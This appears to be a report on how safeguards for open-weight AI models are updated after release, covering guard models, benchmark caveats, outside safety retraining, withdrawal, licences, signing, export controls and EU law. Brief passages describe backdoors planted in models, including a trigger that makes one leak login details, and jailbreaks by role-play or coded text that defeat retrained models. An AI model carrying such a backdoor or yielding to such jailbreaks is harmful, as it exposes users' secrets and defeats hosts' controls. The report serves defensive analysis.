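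Laufer and colleagues found that two models on Hugging Face fine-tuned from the same parent have descriptions more like each other's than like the parent's. If the descriptions changed at random, each should be closer to the parent's. The models' makers probably wanted similar products or used software that filled in the same standard text, rather than copying each other. Shared tools or customers could make two developers' safety training similar in the same way.

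Stronger evidence of copying would come from details that two developers are unlikely to invent independently. It means very little that two models both refuse requests to plan a robbery, but if they also refuse the same odd set of harmless questions in the same words, one has probably learned from the other or both from a common source. Matching examples in the two training sets would be even stronger evidence, but outsiders can check for those only when both developers publish their data.

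Dates can help show where a safeguard came from if they include the start of training as well as the release. If a developer began using a practice before anyone had published it, the developer did not copy it from a paper. To test for distillation, a laboratory could train the same base model with and without another model's outputs and check whether that model's distinctive refusals appear only when its outputs are used. Dated training records would often show the source more directly, and developers could release them without publishing the safety data.

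## Updating safeguards for weights already released

A developer cannot change the copies of a model that other people hold, but hosts can often add filters, outside groups can publish repaired versions, and governments can put pressure on the companies that distribute or run the model. These measures mostly help people who already want the model to behave safely. Someone who wants harmful answers and runs a private copy can ignore nearly all of them.

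UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* sorts the measures for open-weight models into changes to the model, changes to the software around it, and procedures. The institute rates how well each one works, but describes the ratings as its researchers' best guesses.

### Guard models with fixed categories

Guard models are the easiest safeguard to change because they sit outside the main model. Anyone can put a new guard in front of an old model, even one from a family that its developer has stopped extending, such as Llama.

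*Llama Guard* (2023) introduced Meta's first guard model, a version of Llama 2 that labelled prompts and answers as safe or unsafe under six categories of harm. The categories were part of the guard model's prompt, so developers could edit them, but Meta had trained the model on its own list.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from September 2025, has a third label besides "safe" and "unsafe": "controversial", for content that some services would allow and others would not. A host can block this content (strict mode) or let it through (loose mode). To find the borderline cases, Alibaba trained versions of the classifier on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples and applied the new label wherever their classifications differed. One variant checks an answer while the main model is still generating it, so a host can stop the answer partway.

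Researchers usually score guards with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really break the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking items that the guard flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports an average F1 of 90.0 for the 8-billion-parameter version on seven English tests of prompts, compared with 79.4 for Llama Guard 3 and 75.9 for Llama Guard 4. But Alibaba calculated the 90.0 by taking the better score from the model's strict and loose modes on each test. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 86, level with WildGuard, an older guard. The loose mode scored 82.8 on one test and the strict mode 68.9, while on another the loose mode scored 76.0 and the strict mode 91.4, so much of what looks like error in a guard is probably disagreement about what the rules should be.

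### Changing a guard by rewriting its policy

Newer guard models take written rules as input along with the content they check. OpenAI released two, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), each model reasons about the policy it receives and then labels the content. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that they grew out of an internal tool that lets OpenAI change its policies faster than it could retrain a classifier.

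Mistral's Shieldstral, from July 2026, is much smaller, with 3 billion parameters. It answers one yes-or-no question at a time, such as "Does this content promote violence?", and turns its raw scores for the two possible answers, z_yes and z_no, into a number between 0 and 1:

s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

Mistral treats a score above 0.5 as a violation. A host can rewrite the question or move the threshold, and neither requires any training.

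Suppose a company runs a homework helper on an open-weight model and finds pupils using it to write insults about their classmates. The company could update a guard of this kind in an afternoon.

1. Someone writes a rule that describes the insults and says what remains acceptable, such as discussing bullying in a novel.
2. The company runs the guard on old conversations that people have already labelled, first with the existing policy and then with the new one.
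3. It reads the cases in which the verdict changed, and rewrites the rule if the guard has started blocking essays about novels.
4. It replaces the policy text, which takes effect with the next message.
5. If complaints rise, it restores the old text.

The company can do all of this without the original developer's help and without changing either model's weights. But it has to pay to run a second model, and someone has to notice the problem first.

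### How accurately guards follow a new policy

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi et al., 2026) tested its guard model on 52 narrow categories of harm, named and divided differently from those in its training data. For each question, the test included texts that matched it and harmful texts that did not. If the question was about physical violence, for example, the correct answer for a text about kidnapping was no. Shieldstral scored an F1 of 91.3, compared with 94.1 for the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard. On ordinary text safety tests, the two tied at 84.9. Mistral built the test itself, using much the same method as for some of its training data, so a host's own rules may well be harder for the model to apply.

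Shieldstral's ability to follow unfamiliar rules seems to come largely from training on examples that pair the same text with two closely related questions, one to answer yes and the other no. A version trained only on public safety datasets scored 61.1 on a similar set of questions, and its score rose to 84.4 after Mistral added the paired examples. The final version caught 85.7% of the violations in that set.

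OpenAI's own results suggest that guard models are unreliable when given many policies at once. In its internal test, a model gets credit only if it labels an item correctly under every one of several policies. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard did this 46.3% of the time and GPT-5 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples did better than these models on complex tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the policy-reading models when developers have too few examples to train a good classifier, or when explainable labels matter more than speed.

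A guard can also reach the right verdict without relying much on the policy. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested for this by deleting only the rule that a piece of content broke, which should have changed the verdict to safe. They also reordered the rules, which should not have affected the verdict.

| Model | Verdict changed to safe when the broken rule was gone | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, other orders |
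|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | 64% | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 82% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B, a guard made for written policies | 36% | 81.7% | 74.2% |

DynaGuard was the most accurate of the three in the original order but the worst at following an edit to the policy. It had apparently learned what harmful content usually looks like, and kept flagging it after the rule against it was removed. A host that loosened its policy would therefore often see no change. The failure matters less for a host that adds a rule against something the guard already flags.

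Reasoning helped on both checks, but guards that reason at length ran more than ten times slower in these tests. The researchers propose a guard that compresses its reasoning into a few internal steps it never writes out. Their version ran about 11 times faster than the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B.

Long policies seem to be less of a problem. The 8-billion-parameter guard in *AdaGuard* (2026) judged content correctly 88.4% of the time when the policy had 51 to 100 rules. Identifying the complete set of broken rules is harder, and the guard did so in 77.1% of cases across the whole test. A user who appeals a block could therefore get the wrong explanation.

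For images, *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses a stricter measure that would also suit text. It tests a guard on the same image under two policies that require opposite verdicts, and gives credit only if both verdicts are correct. A guard that always blocks violent images would score zero. Hosts could run a small test like this whenever they edit a policy, because a high average score does not show that the guard applies the edited policy.

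Even an accurate guard protects only the services that run it.

### Repaired versions made by outsiders

Some outside groups have tried to repair the model itself. DeepSeek's distilled R1 models had not gone through the training stage that rewarded harmlessness, and in April 2025 researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere released safer versions called RealSafe-R1. They had R1 write 15,000 examples of reasoning that ended in a suitable refusal, then fine-tuned the distilled models on them. They reported that the new models resisted harmful requests and jailbreaks better and reasoned as well as before. They attributed the preserved reasoning ability to using examples written by R1, which kept the training text close to what the models already produced.

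In September 2025 Huawei and Zhejiang University announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a retrained version of the full-sized R1. Huawei reported that it blocked nearly all ordinary harmful requests, but only about 40% of those disguised with role-play, invented scenarios or coded text. The original R1 had much the same weakness. Huawei also reported that the retraining reduced the model's performance by less than 1%.

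Huawei also counted politically sensitive content among the harms it wanted the model to avoid. Seven months earlier, the American company Perplexity had retrained R1 to answer questions that the Chinese government censors. Both companies presented their versions as improvements, so a user choosing a modified model has to check which behaviors its developer considered faults.

Outsiders have better tools for this work than they had in 2023. Alibaba used Qwen3Guard to score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and reported that the model became much safer while remaining about as helpful. Anyone can do the same with a published guard model, although the retrained model will also learn the guard's mistakes. Retraining can also reduce over-refusal, as researchers in Shanghai found with gpt-oss-20b.

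It is unclear how many people switched to RealSafe-R1 or DeepSeek-R1-Safe. Users are often slow to adopt an update even when the original developer publishes it. Later fine-tuning can also undo the safeguards added by an update, as it can other safety tuning.

### Withdrawing a model

The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in October 2022. People later discovered that it could produce sexual images of children. The start-up Runway removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024, but it was still circulating widely in late 2025, according to the publication Transformer.

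Withdrawing a model stops new users from finding the official copy and can break software that downloads the files automatically. Some maintainers of that software will switch to a newer model, while others will look for an unofficial copy of the old one and may end up with files that somebody has altered. The developer can reduce this risk by offering a safer replacement at the same address.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was available for nearly two years before its removal, which gave people plenty of time to save a copy. Those who wanted the model for the thing that led to its removal had the strongest reason to keep one.

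### What licences can and cannot change

The licences for BLOOM and Stable Diffusion 1.5 included a clause asking users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model. Responsible companies might take that clause seriously, but neither developer could see which version anyone was using.

Licences also differ in how much control they leave the developer after release.

| Models | Limits on use | What someone who passes the model on must do | When the developer can end permission |
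|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 and 4 | A list of prohibited uses | Include Meta's licence | When a user breaks the terms |
| Gemma 1 to 3 | A list of prohibited uses | Include Google's terms and bind the recipient to the limits | When a user breaks the terms |
| Gemma 4 | None | Include the Apache 2.0 licence and notices | Only for patent rights, if the user sues over patents |

Google switched to Apache 2.0 with Gemma 4 in April 2026. The earlier terms reserved Google's right to restrict misuse remotely, though it probably could not have done this to a copy running offline. Google has no contractual ground for objecting to a harmful use of Gemma 4, but the use may still be illegal, and a platform can still remove a derivative that breaks the platform's rules.

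The change probably did little to reduce safety. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that the Chinese military had used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited military use, and concludes that what people can technically do with the weights matters more than what the licence permits. The older terms did give Google one practical way to enforce them, which was to tell a hosting company that a particular customer or derivative was in breach.

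### What hosts and companies can do

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for organisations that run open-weight models. Its main point is that these organisations may have to supply controls that a closed model's provider would handle, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend establishing where a model came from before testing how it behaves. With cryptographic signing, this works as follows:

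1. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the model's files. Changing any part of a file changes the fingerprint.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key and publishes the signature.
3. Whoever downloads the files computes the fingerprint again and checks it against the signature, using a public key that matches the secret one.
4. If the check fails, the files are not the ones the developer signed.

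According to the guidance, an organisation that receives an unsigned model should record the model's integrity as an open risk. Testing can't replace a signature check because someone may have trained the model to misbehave only when it sees a particular trigger. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to alter Qwen2.5 7B Instruct so that it revealed a project's login details when it saw the trigger. In another study, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a hidden behaviour by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

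The files can also be dangerous, because some older formats can run hidden code when someone opens them. By April 2025 the company Protect AI had found more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, according to War on the Rocks. Suspicious files are not necessarily malicious, so this count is weak evidence of how many models would have harmed anyone.

A signature confirms who published the files and that nobody has changed them since. It does not show that the model is safe, since the maker of a model without refusals can also sign it. Signing still helps with updates. When a developer announces a flaw in one version, an organisation that has recorded its models' fingerprints can quickly check whether and where it runs that version.

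Microsoft and NVIDIA also warn that retraining and redistributing weights may be too slow to keep up with new threats. They advise companies to keep controls they can change quickly, including input and output filters, access and rate limits, and human oversight. These service-level safeguards don't come with downloaded weights, but a host can rebuild most of them. If the model acts as an agent, the host can also restrict its access to sensitive information such as passwords, so that it can't reveal them even if its refusals fail.

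Both companies sell products for running AI and benefit when customers feel able to use open models safely. The advice is still sensible, but it is hard for a small organisation to follow. A bank can keep an inventory of its models and watch for new attacks, but a school that installed a free chatbot probably can't, and would be safer with a hosting company that does this work for it.

### Where export controls can still have an effect

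Governments can quickly restrict access to a model that stays on its developer's computers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to make two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, available to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

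Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2 four days after that order. A letter to Z.AI could not have disabled the copies people had downloaded by the end of the month. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, meaning places where a government can pressure someone whose cooperation others need. Measures that several governments have taken or proposed suggest where these might be.

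| Point of control | Who has to comply | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Before the weights are public | The developer | Earlier releases, and developers in other countries |
| Chips and other supplies for developers | Chip makers and other exporters | Models that developers have already trained |
| Hosting | Cloud and hosting companies in the country | Foreign hosts and private copies |
| Use by businesses | Companies subject to the country's export law | People who are already breaking the law |

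Only safeguards applied before the weights are released can keep a dangerous model from spreading at all. China's draft export rules and DeepSeek's own conditions for release would both apply at that stage. Thinking Machines' proposed staged release would also help, because a government could still intervene while users had access only through an API. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, the columnist Thorbecke interprets China's proposal as a demonstration that it can stop the flow of open models, not a decision to do so now.

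In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering measures at two of the other points. Lawfare described a plan to put Moonshot on the Entity List, which would require American exporters to get licences before supplying it, and an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. A listing could slow Moonshot's next model but would not affect copies of Kimi K3. Liability for hosts would affect more users immediately, but most would be ordinary customers. Some might then run the weights themselves, without the monitoring that a good host provides.

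Hosts can do more to limit misuse of large models than small ones. Few criminals own the servers needed to run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so a cloud company that checks its customers could be a real obstacle. Such checks are useless against a model that runs on a laptop, and developers keep making small models more capable.

Cautious companies also have a legal reason to review which models they use. The *National Law Review* article warns that a business subject to American export law can risk a violation through the way it interacts with a Chinese model. A review for export compliance, however, might not make any model safer.

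An article in Just Security objects more broadly that attempts to keep particular people away from public information would not fully work and could also damage innovation and American influence. The Biden administration's controls on model weights had covered only closed models, and the article recommends deciding how to release each model according to its risks. The objection seems right for weights that are already public, but it is less convincing against controls before publication, when the information is not yet public.

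### What EU law requires of developers and modifiers

The European Union's AI Act places duties on anyone who provides a general-purpose model in the EU, including developers based elsewhere. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Models on the market before 2 August 2025, including R1, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, have until August 2027 to comply. This extension does not cover gpt-oss, which was released on 5 August 2025.

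| Who | Main duties in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content |
| Provider of a free and open-source model without systemic risk | The copyright policy and the public summary |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk, open or closed | Everything in the first row, plus model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
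| Someone who modifies a model | None of these, unless the change uses more than about a third of the original training computation; then the duties cover the change |

A model qualifies as free and open-source only if its licence lets people use, change and share it freely, as Apache 2.0 and MIT do. The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that impose limits based on the number of users or require a separate commercial agreement for some uses. Llama's licence has a limit based on the number of users. The licences for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4 require some companies to make a separate agreement, so these models probably do not qualify either.

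Regulators presume that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate is

training computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek trained V3, the basis of R1, with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold for other reasons, but the presumption alone would leave R1 in the category with lighter obligations despite its weakness against jailbreaks.

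By the same estimate, someone modifying V3 would have to train it on roughly 5 trillion tokens before becoming a provider. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million in their longest attempt to restore filtered knowledge to a much smaller model. Almost everyone who fine-tunes a model therefore stays far below the limit, whether they are building a customer-service tool or removing the model's refusals. This spares small companies obligations they could not meet, but it also means these rules do not require the maker of a popular derivative to check whether the original safeguards survived. Other laws may still apply to the product or to a harmful use.

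The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release. Özcan and colleagues write that the code encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and telling people who build on a model about its risks. Knowing those risks could help a willing host choose a guard or replace a flawed version.

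The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, the provider could comply only by taking down its own files and asking platforms to remove theirs.
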